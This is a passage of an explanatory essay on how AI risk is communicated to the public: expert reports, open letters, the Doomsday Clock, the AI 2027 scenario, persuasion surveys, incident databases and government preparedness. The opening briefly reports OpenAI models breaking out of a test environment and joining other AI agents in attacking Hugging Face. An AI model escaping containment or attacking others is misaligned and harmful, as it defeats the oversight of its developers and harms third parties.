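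Readers can easily miss two limits of the second edition. Its evidence stops before December 2025, so "current systems" doesn't include anything released since then. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and joined other AI agents in attacking the technology firm Hugging Face. The attack ended, so it doesn't fit the definition of loss of control, but a reader would want to know about it. The second edition also covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable AI. The first edition included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, and a footnote in the second explains their absence.

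Readers can check the references, but they have to trust the writers to have chosen and weighed the studies fairly. The breadth of the group offers some protection, since more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the reviewers included both AI companies and their critics. However, the advisers gave only technical feedback, so a government's nomination of an adviser doesn't mean it endorses the contents. Bengio signed the best-known public warning about extinction, which readers may reasonably take into account.

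### Statements and resignations

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability of extinction, no account of how it would happen and no proposal for preventing it. This probably helped it gather signatures, since people who disagreed on these points could still sign. But readers get no reasons to examine, so they have to trust the signatories' judgement.

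A more recent statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, makes a specific request. On 28 July 2026, AI company employees urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The blogger thezvi put the total at 1,224 signatures a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A first-day copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The public therefore had to trust that the organisers had checked the identities of nearly a quarter of the signatories.

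One person's testimony can reach more people than a petition. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is over. The post had 153 million views in its first 36 hours, according to Common Dreams. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, points out in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) that such claims were hardly new in AI circles, and thinks the message spread because safety researchers inside the companies then supported it. One of those researchers, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

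These two claims differ in that Coxon's includes no probability and Hubinger's covers a longer period. Both are good evidence of what people in the industry believe. But to accept that the belief is correct, a reader has to trust that working on AI makes someone a good judge of where it leads.

### How a clock gets its time

Scientists from the atomic bomb project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists after Hiroshima. In 1947 the magazine introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. Its Science and Security Board sets the time each year after consulting the Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). In January 2026 the Science and Security Board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

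UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists AI as only one reason for the change, along with conflicts between nuclear powers, the approaching end of an American-Russian nuclear treaty and slow progress on climate change. The Bulletin's section on AI discusses disinformation, new pathogens and the use of AI in nuclear command. It doesn't mention superintelligence, so anyone who cites the Clock as a measure of that danger is misreading it.

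The physicist Lawrence Krauss, who then chaired the Board of Sponsors, described how the clock is set in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* in 2018. The members examine each threat, argue at length and settle on a number that he called "frankly arbitrary". He thought the direction of movement mattered more than the time itself. He also expected the steps to get smaller near midnight, because people want some room left before doomsday. The hands moved 30 seconds that year and four seconds in 2026, but the difference doesn't show in which year the danger grew more.

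A probability refers to a defined event within a defined period, such as a recession next year, on a scale from impossible to certain. The Clock has no period, and its seconds have no fixed size. Eighty-five seconds is about 0.1% of a day, but that is neither the chance of catastrophe nor the share of time remaining. Readers have to trust the board's overall sense of danger and can't later check whether it was right.

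IMD, a Swiss business school, borrowed the image for a narrower subject. On its clock, midnight is when AI with broad abilities could escape human control and do significant harm. IMD set the clock at 29 minutes to midnight in 2024, then moved it to 20 minutes (IMD, 2025) and to 18 in March 2026 (IMD, 2026).

To set its clock, IMD monitors more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds for changes in AI's sophistication, its autonomy, its ability to act in the physical world, and its regulation. Experts then interpret the results. IMD publishes its reasons for each change, which in March included the release of four leading models within 25 days. But the data system is proprietary, and the public explanation gives no formula for converting developments into minutes. Readers can therefore confirm that the models were released, but they can't determine why IMD moved the clock by two minutes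 rather than five.

IMD says the clock is not a prediction and should raise awareness, not alarm. Its page could still confuse people. The current time at the top is 18 minutes, but an answer further down still gives 29. Another answer lists California's SB 1047 as a promising regulatory effort, although the governor vetoed that bill in 2024. The two clocks also use unrelated scales, so someone who compares them might wrongly conclude that AI is a relatively distant threat because 18 minutes is nearly 13 times as long as 85 seconds.

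### A story and a set of answers

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as AI takes over more and more of its research. Its writers called it their "best guess", based on trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI, but said they were highly uncertain. One of them, Eli Lifland, says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they chose a story because a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and people are more likely to read it to the end.

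A story makes the long chain of reasoning easier to follow, because readers can see how one step might lead to the next. But added detail can make events seem more likely when it should make them seem less likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although a break for any reason must be at least as likely as a break after an invasion. Readers of *AI 2027* have to trust dozens of such details, or remember to treat them as illustrations.

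The scenario *AI 2027* has two endings, and in one of them people slow down and keep control. Yet even critics can mistake it for a firm prediction. El Louadi describes both it and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade.

Forecasts also change after readers have finished the story, so someone who reads only the original will miss the updates. When the AI Futures Project revised its estimates, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, says that this and other articles contained substantial errors. In July 2026 the project released a successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*. By August its forecast timelines had become slightly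 shorter again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

AISafety.info, founded by the YouTuber Rob Miles, lets people start from their own doubts, typically ones such as why nobody could simply switch a dangerous system off. This suits an argument with many steps, because a reader stuck on one can go straight to it. The people behind the site generally consider the risk serious, so visitors have to trust them to choose the strongest objections and state them fairly.

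### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that training on human writing might help AI understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

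Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, with 129 respondents to the first survey and 113 to the second. They could match 89 people who completed both. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the researchers report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change sound larger than it was. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Because the median is reported as the midpoint of a range, a few people moving up one range could raise it by 20 points.

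People who knew less about the subject changed more:

| Earlier familiarity, by their own account | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts comes from two people, too few to support any conclusion. The pattern in the other groups is clearer, but people reported their earlier familiarity only in the second survey. Someone who had just heard many new arguments might have decided that they had known less beforehand than they thought.

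The survey does show that some people changed their answers, and outside news is an unlikely explanation because they were asked only about an hour apart. But without a control group, it can't show why they changed. The cause could have been the arguments, the speaker's manner, an hour of thinking about extinction or a wish to agree with the room. If the researchers had randomly assigned some of the audience to hear a sceptic instead, they could have learned whether this particular case was responsible. They would also have needed to ask again weeks later to find out whether the change lasted.

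The results also do not apply to the general public. The participants had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

People also became more confident in their estimates, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. Skilful persuasion would produce the same pattern, even if the arguments were bad. The survey had no factual questions, so it can't show whether anyone became better informed.

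### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics object mainly that alarm about catastrophe draws attention away from other concerns. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop discussing an AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. A House of Lords committee did not rule out catastrophe, but it considered the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* relates that warning to the global South, and asks whose lives people have in mind when they rank extinction as the top risk.

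*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested part of this objection. The experiments involved 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the result. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

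Headlines about existential risk from AI raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms. In the second, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop, and every group in it considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

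Because the experiments assigned people at random, they are much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Harvard survey. They count against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop worrying about bias or job losses. But participants read five headlines once, not months of coverage. They also rated the risks separately, so they could be very concerned about both, whereas a government with a limited budget and timetable has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open whether such stories shift funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

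*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains what critics would have to prove to show that talk of extinction distracts institutions from real harms. One version of their argument is that such talk creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from those harms. But ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the fears, and even if the talk did increase investment, present harms would not necessarily receive less attention.

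### Should the public hear the worst case?

People who favour plain warnings argue that silence is riskier. *Big bang, low bar* answers Nature's editorial with a general principle of risk management: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Krauss defended the Doomsday Clock by arguing that governments will do nothing about a danger if the public isn't worried about it, so scientists should use emotional tools if they have to.

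Krauss also accepted that people might become so frightened and depressed that they did nothing. Witte's research on fear would predict this reaction when a warning offers no workable response. The Bulletin tries to avoid it by listing policies that would turn the clock's hands back and urging readers to press their governments, whereas the 2023 sentence about extinction suggests no action for readers to take.

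Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that fear of extinction mobilises people for long. They report that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raise concern about AI more readily, and that their own message tests support this. However, their goal is public engagement, and the most engaging message may not be the one that best explains the danger.

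In both the Harvard survey and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people took the risk of catastrophe more seriously afterwards. This could be undue alarm or a correction, depending on how large the risk really is, which neither study could measure. The studies also don't establish whether people lost sleep or avoided the subject.

These experiments don't test the suspicion that warnings serve AI companies. Bremmer (2026), in *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*, considers the argument for doom vague and thinks the hype helps companies that are close to listing their shares. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, and an established company may cope with strict rules more easily than a new rival. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also acknowledged in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the company helped shape the wording of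 *Pacing the Frontier*, which weakens the view that the statement was a revolt by employees. OpenAI's involvement doesn't show that the warning is false, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic before he made his own warning.

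## Whom and what do existing tools leave out?

Only two of nearly 400 AI auditing tools tried to communicate risks to non-specialists, according to *The Atlas of AI Incidents in Mobile Computing* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024). But the count comes from a survey with a different purpose. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) looked at tools for people who audit AI systems.

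Ojewale and colleagues began in August 2022 with 148 tools from research papers, news articles, government reports, existing lists and interviews with auditors. Further searches, mostly in English, brought the total to 390 by September 2023. The researchers then sorted the tools by audit stage. More than 100 help auditors measure how well a model performs. Two help them communicate the results to a broader audience, both by turning datasets into charts.

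A chart of a dataset explains little to someone who has just lost a benefit, so even the count of two may be too high. But the survey puts public education in another category, the discovery of harms, which also includes the AI Incident Database (AIID) and a toolkit for communities from the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington, so it doesn't show how many tools served the public. Ojewale and colleagues did find quite a few tools for collecting reports of harm from the public, but fewer for working with the people affected.

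The number is also out of date. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) proposes a card to inform both technical and non-technical readers about an AI system's risks and benefits. The paper also describes AI Failure Cards, which show a real failure as a comic strip and prompt readers to suggest ways to prevent it. MIT's AI Risk Navigator, the Spanish periodic table of risks and Zhou and colleagues' warning cards all appeared in 2026.

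Bogucka and colleagues made a new tool that shows 54 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices as dots on a map. It starts with a guided story and then lets visitors explore. Two compliance experts classed 29 of these uses as low-risk under the EU AI Act, although news reports had linked all 29 to incidents. This usefully corrects the idea that the green base of the Commission's pyramid means "safe". But because the team chose only uses with incidents, the map can't show what share of low-risk uses cause harm. The team also calls the AIID "verified", although it includes unproven allegations.

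### Three people and their questions

More tools don't help much if they all answer the same questions. The table shows which kind of tool comes closest to answering the questions of each of three people: a parent deciding whether to allow a companion chatbot, a job applicant who suspects that software rejected her, and a citizen who has heard that AI could escape human control.

| Question | Parent | Job applicant | Citizen |
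|---|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong? | Product ratings, such as Common Sense Media's | Explainers, such as AARP's | Expert reports, such as the International AI Safety Report |
| Has it happened? | Incident databases, which include lawsuits over teenagers' deaths | Incident databases, which include the Workday and Eightfold lawsuits | The same expert report, which judged that systems up to late 2025 could not do it |
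| How likely is it? | Nothing | Nothing | Surveys of experts, which measure opinion |
| Does it apply to my case? | Product ratings, if the rater has tested that chatbot | Nothing reliable | Company grades, which judge plans for keeping control |
| What can I do? | Product ratings, in part: the worst one means "not for children" | Very little: AARP's advice is for employers | Very little: the Doomsday Clock's makers urge pressure on governments, but over other dangers |

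The parent is the best served of the three. She can find ratings for several popular chatbots, and the databases give her evidence that the danger is real. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page, which groups related cases, includes a lawsuit by the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon, who allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking. It also lists an incident in which the companion app Replika reportedly lacked protection for minors.

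She can't find out how often such things happen, because incident counts alone don't measure risk. Raaj and McGregor (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that the public therefore can't weigh AI's benefits against its risks in a particular setting. They suggest an approach from public health, where officials expect patchy data on a disease and still judge what stage an outbreak has reached. A panel of specialists would place each type of AI incident in one of six phases. Their main case study is self-driving cars. Companion chatbots have no public equivalent of miles driven, so a panel would have much less data to use.

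The applicant can't even confirm that software was involved in handling her application, because only the employer or its supplier has that information. She usually won't find out from the EU's register, since private employers don't have to register. An incident record could include the name of a product, but usually only after somebody else has sued.

Citizens can find plenty of arguments about AI risk but very little evidence they can check themselves. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect far more detail about their own systems than the public databases contain. If developers don't share it, outsiders can't analyse it or use it to raise public awareness. This matters especially for loss of control, since the earliest signs would probably appear in a company's own tests and logs. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how a system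 evaded its safeguards could help someone repeat it. Citizens would still learn something from a short public summary of what happened and how the company stopped it.

### Readers of other languages

The AIID has made a serious attempt to reach people who don't read English. *Multilingual Incident Reporting* (McGregor and Varela, 2022) announced that the database would index reports in several languages. People can submit a report in any of 133 languages, and software translates it into the languages the site supports.

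The AI Incident Database at first offered its menus in only two languages, English and Spanish. In the Spanish version of the announcement, *Reportes de Incidentes Plurilingüe*, the organisers explain that translating the menus takes time and that they did not trust the weakest machine translations enough to publish them. They chose Spanish because many of their contributors could correct mistakes in it. They give the example of a phone app that offensively mistranslated the title of a book by South Korea's first culture minister. The title means "on the tip of the tongue", but it uses a word that is also sexual slang. By December 2022, people could read the entire site in English, French and Spanish, according to *AI Incident Database System Updates and Recent Developments* (McGregor, 2022).

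The Spanish site is only partly in Spanish. On the 2026 version of its page about chatbot developers, the menus are in Spanish, but some headings are in English, and so are the incident titles and summaries, which a newcomer reads first. The organisers designed the system to translate the news reports attached to each record, which may be why the editors' own text stays in English.

The OECD's monitor can create the opposite problem. OECD's *Teen Suicide Lawsuit Sparks Debate Over AI Chatbot Responsibility* (2025) concerns a lawsuit against the companion app Character.AI. It shows Spanish-language newspaper headlines, each with an explanation in English, so a reader needs both languages to follow it. The explanation first says the chatbot's use "is alleged" to have led to the harm but ends by treating this as fact, so a translator, human or machine, would have to decide which to believe.

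Many web browsers can now translate a whole page, and machine translation has improved since 2022, so language is a smaller obstacle than it was. But translation doesn't change which cases a database contains or what developers have tested. The AIID's cases still lean towards English-language news, and a perfect Swahili translation of a chatbot's system card might still describe only how safely the chatbot behaves in English. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) recommends that developers publish which languages a model supports and how well it performs in each. Those results would be more useful than a translated system card to a family that talks to a chatbot in Swahili.

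### Disability and numeracy

Disabled people appear in these tools mainly as victims. For example, the AIID has a page for "People with disabilities in South Korea" because a chatbot called Luda allegedly made derogatory remarks about them. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday also alleges disability discrimination. It is much harder to find evidence that anyone has designed these tools with disabled readers or tested whether those readers can use them.

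The map by Bogucka and colleagues has some helpful features, such as large type, strong contrast and thick borders. But it marks the level of risk by colour, and visitors have to hover over or click on small dots to learn what they stand for. That could be difficult for someone who can't control a mouse precisely, has trouble telling colours apart or uses a screen reader. A plain list of the same 54 cases, with the risk level written out, would avoid most of these problems.

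Bogucka and colleagues also say that countable dots suit people with limited numeracy. This is plausible because icon arrays have helped such people, but the dots represent only the cases that the team selected. The team reports no tests with users, so the benefit remains a prediction.

Wilson and colleagues warn that lay people may understand a risk differently from the experts who describe it, however careful the experts are. Some lay people, such as managers choosing hiring software, have to make decisions based on a risk assessment. If they misunderstand it, their decisions can harm people who never saw it. Wilson and colleagues call for research that combines risk communication with AI literacy, which would need to include people who find numbers hard.

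### Poorer countries

People in poorer countries also appear in the records more often than the records are written for them. The AIID describes workers in Nairobi who reported lasting psychological trauma after labelling graphic text for OpenAI's content filters. Some former workers later petitioned Kenya's parliament for stronger protection. The parents of the boy in Lebanon filed their lawsuit in California. A family in a similar position would need to know whether a foreign court would hear their case, who could represent them and what it would cost, but the records weren't designed to provide that information.

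The makers of these tools know little about such readers. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is mainly English-language tools from Western organisations. Their translated searches, including on the Chinese search engine Baidu, found nothing new, but they think that other tools probably exist. The format can also be a barrier, because many people in poorer countries go online only by phone, and a spreadsheet as long as MIT's catalogue of risks is hard to read on a small screen.

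Adapting a tool for another place takes more than translation. Somebody also has to find out which AI systems people there encounter and whom they would ask for help. Where most people find work through relatives, for example, a warning about cloned voices asking for mobile payments may be more useful than one about hiring software.

### Children

Nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used an AI chatbot or companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey reported in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows* (2026). Yet tools about children's safety are mostly aimed at parents. The incident databases are unsuitable for a ten-year-old because many of the cases about minors involve suicide, sexual images or school shootings.

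Younger children can also fall outside the protections under debate. ChatGPT for Teens is for users aged 13 to 17, so even an excellent review of its settings would not help parents whose 11-year-old uses the ordinary version.

Very young children may encounter AI through toys. OECD's *AI-Powered Toys Cause Emotional Harm to Young Children Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) summarises a University of Cambridge study of talking toys such as Gabbo. The toys often misread children's emotions and gave inappropriate or dismissive replies. A parent who found this entry would learn about a problem that the packaging is unlikely to mention. But the summary then discusses the need for tighter regulation in the UK and doesn't suggest anything a parent could do, such as listening in on the first few conversations.

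Children need a different kind of explanation than parents do. "This toy can sound as if it knows how you feel, but it often gets it wrong" is short and true, and implies that the child should talk to a person about feelings instead. Designers would have to test such sentences with children, who may understand them differently than adults do. Comic strips like the AI Failure Cards might suit older children, though they were designed to collect ideas from non-technical adults.

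### Warnings that come with instructions

Practical advice already exists for some dangers. In December 2024, the FBI published a notice about criminals who use generative AI for fraud, for example by cloning someone's voice to convince relatives that the person is in trouble. It advised families to agree on a secret word to confirm who is calling. It also told people to hang up on a suspicious caller who claims to be from a bank or other organisation, find the real number themselves and ring it. In May 2025, after criminals impersonated senior American officials in text and voice messages, the FBI advised people to protect their accounts with a second login step and never to give anyone the code.

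The FBI's 2024 notice suggests that families agree on a secret word. A man who gets a call in his daughter's voice could use this advice immediately, whereas MIT's catalogue would only give him a category. He doesn't need to understand how voice cloning works or decide whether the voice is fake. The advice should also last, because a secret word works just as well against a perfect imitation, as long as the family keeps it secret. The notice also suggested looking for distorted hands and other flaws in images, which becomes less useful as the technology improves.

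Advice can also make a threat seem manageable. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI tools. It said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Readers learn about both the threat and a response that works, a distinction drawn from Witte's research on fear.

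The AI Incident Database (AIID) offers no such advice at present. Its *Database Roadmap* acknowledges that the database "only presents the problems". The organisers plan to add resources on preventing incidents, but these are meant for product and engineering teams. The advice in McGregor (2026), *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, is for corporations and governments.

Fraud has better advice than the other subjects because the victim of a scam makes the final decision to send the money, so one habit can stop the harm. A job applicant doesn't control the employer's software, and no household precaution would keep a powerful AI system under human control. People can still do something about these problems, even if they can't solve them completely. An applicant can save the job advertisement and the rejection email, ask the employer whether software scored her, and find out which agency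 handles discrimination complaints. A citizen can ask a candidate which safety tests AI companies should have to pass. Anyone who gives this advice should be honest that these steps don't guarantee a result.

### Do governments fill the gap?

The broadest recent comparison is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the work, which used public documents to assess how well 24 countries are prepared for risks from the most capable AI.

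One of the 22 indicators combines public participation, media oversight, risk communication and AI literacy. "Nearly 40%" of the 24 countries, which must be nine, have "relatively stable arrangements" for it. The scoring doesn't show that these nine governments give the public good advice about AI.

For this indicator, the researchers asked whether each country had done five things:

1. consulted the public on AI policy or legislation since 2024
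2. published a summary of the comments or explained how it handled them
3. issued official advice on AI risks to the public
4. set up a national programme for AI literacy or skills
5. opened a complaints or reporting channel that covers AI.

A country has "relatively stable arrangements" if it has done the first and either the second or the fifth, so it can qualify without publishing any advice. A government that asks for comments on a draft AI law and publishes a summary of the replies would count among the nine. A government that issues clear advice on cloned voices, teaches AI literacy in schools and takes complaints about AI, but hasn't held a consultation, would not, although it has done more to help a worried parent or a rejected applicant.

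Only the highest of the five grades requires all five steps. The study combines the answers, so it doesn't show which governments publish advice or which accept complaints. A channel also counts only if it mentions AI. This could exclude an equality agency that has handled unfair hiring for decades, even though it might be the right place for an applicant to go. The researchers add that something might exist even if they found no evidence of it.

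The sample also includes few poorer countries. Of its 24 countries, 13 are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and only three (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) have lower incomes. The high-income countries were better prepared overall, but the researchers warn against applying their findings to countries outside the sample. They recommend low-cost tools and materials in local languages, and reporting channels that protect people's privacy and give them a reply.

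The study would be more useful to the public if it listed the five answers separately for each country. Readers could then see at once whether their government offers advice, a place to complain, both or neither.

### Who visits, and who pays?

*Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports that the AIID had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, without advertising. That is a large audience for a specialist archive, but small compared with the number of people who use AI. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 243 million people in the United States alone were using chatbots each week by the end of that year, or about 600 for every AIID user worldwide.

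Programs collecting data probably accounted for much of the site's traffic in November 2025. That month, the site sent out as much data as nearly 80,000 downloads of the complete database, and in December its hosting costs jumped. McGregor attributed this to "users (and agents?)". Even if all 400,000 of the year's users had visited in November, one in five would have had to download the whole database to account for that much data, which hardly any parent or job applicant would do.

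The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports more than 370,000 website users and 800,000 views, but doesn't state the period. These figures work out to a little over two views per user and don't show whether visitors found anything helpful. The testimonials on the same page come from researchers, company executives and policy specialists, and the Initiative says its purpose is to help decision-makers.

Visitor numbers don't measure whether a tool left anyone better informed. Someone who read the OECD's summary of the Workday case and wrongly concluded that Mobley had won would still count as a user. Visitor numbers can also understate a tool's influence, since journalists pass on what they find. To learn more, researchers would have to ask visitors why they came, what they understood and what they did next. Peter Vartarian at MIT is leading what the Initiative calls the first study of how people use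 incident databases across the field.

The AIID also has a tight budget and needs money for upkeep. McGregor thinks charitable grants suit new projects better than maintenance. He is looking for long-term sponsors in the governance, risk and compliance industry, which helps companies follow rules and manage risks. A one-year trial offers a few sponsors early access to data, a chance to associate their brands with the database and "direct input" into its development.

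This choice is understandable because compliance firms use the records and can pay for them, and the public benefits if their money keeps the archive free and online. But the choice gives paying professionals another way to ask for what they need. A compliance firm might want finer categories or faster data feeds, while a parent might want a Spanish summary and a telephone number. Parents are unlikely to become sponsors, so the organisers would need another way to hear from readers like them, such as reserved places on an advisory panel.

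Limited staff time already affects what ordinary readers get. The AI Incident Database published a roundup of new cases every month for the first seven months of 2024, then about every two months, and has published one every three months since late 2025, while the number of new records has grown. These roundups are among the few parts of the site where an editor explains how cases relate to one another.
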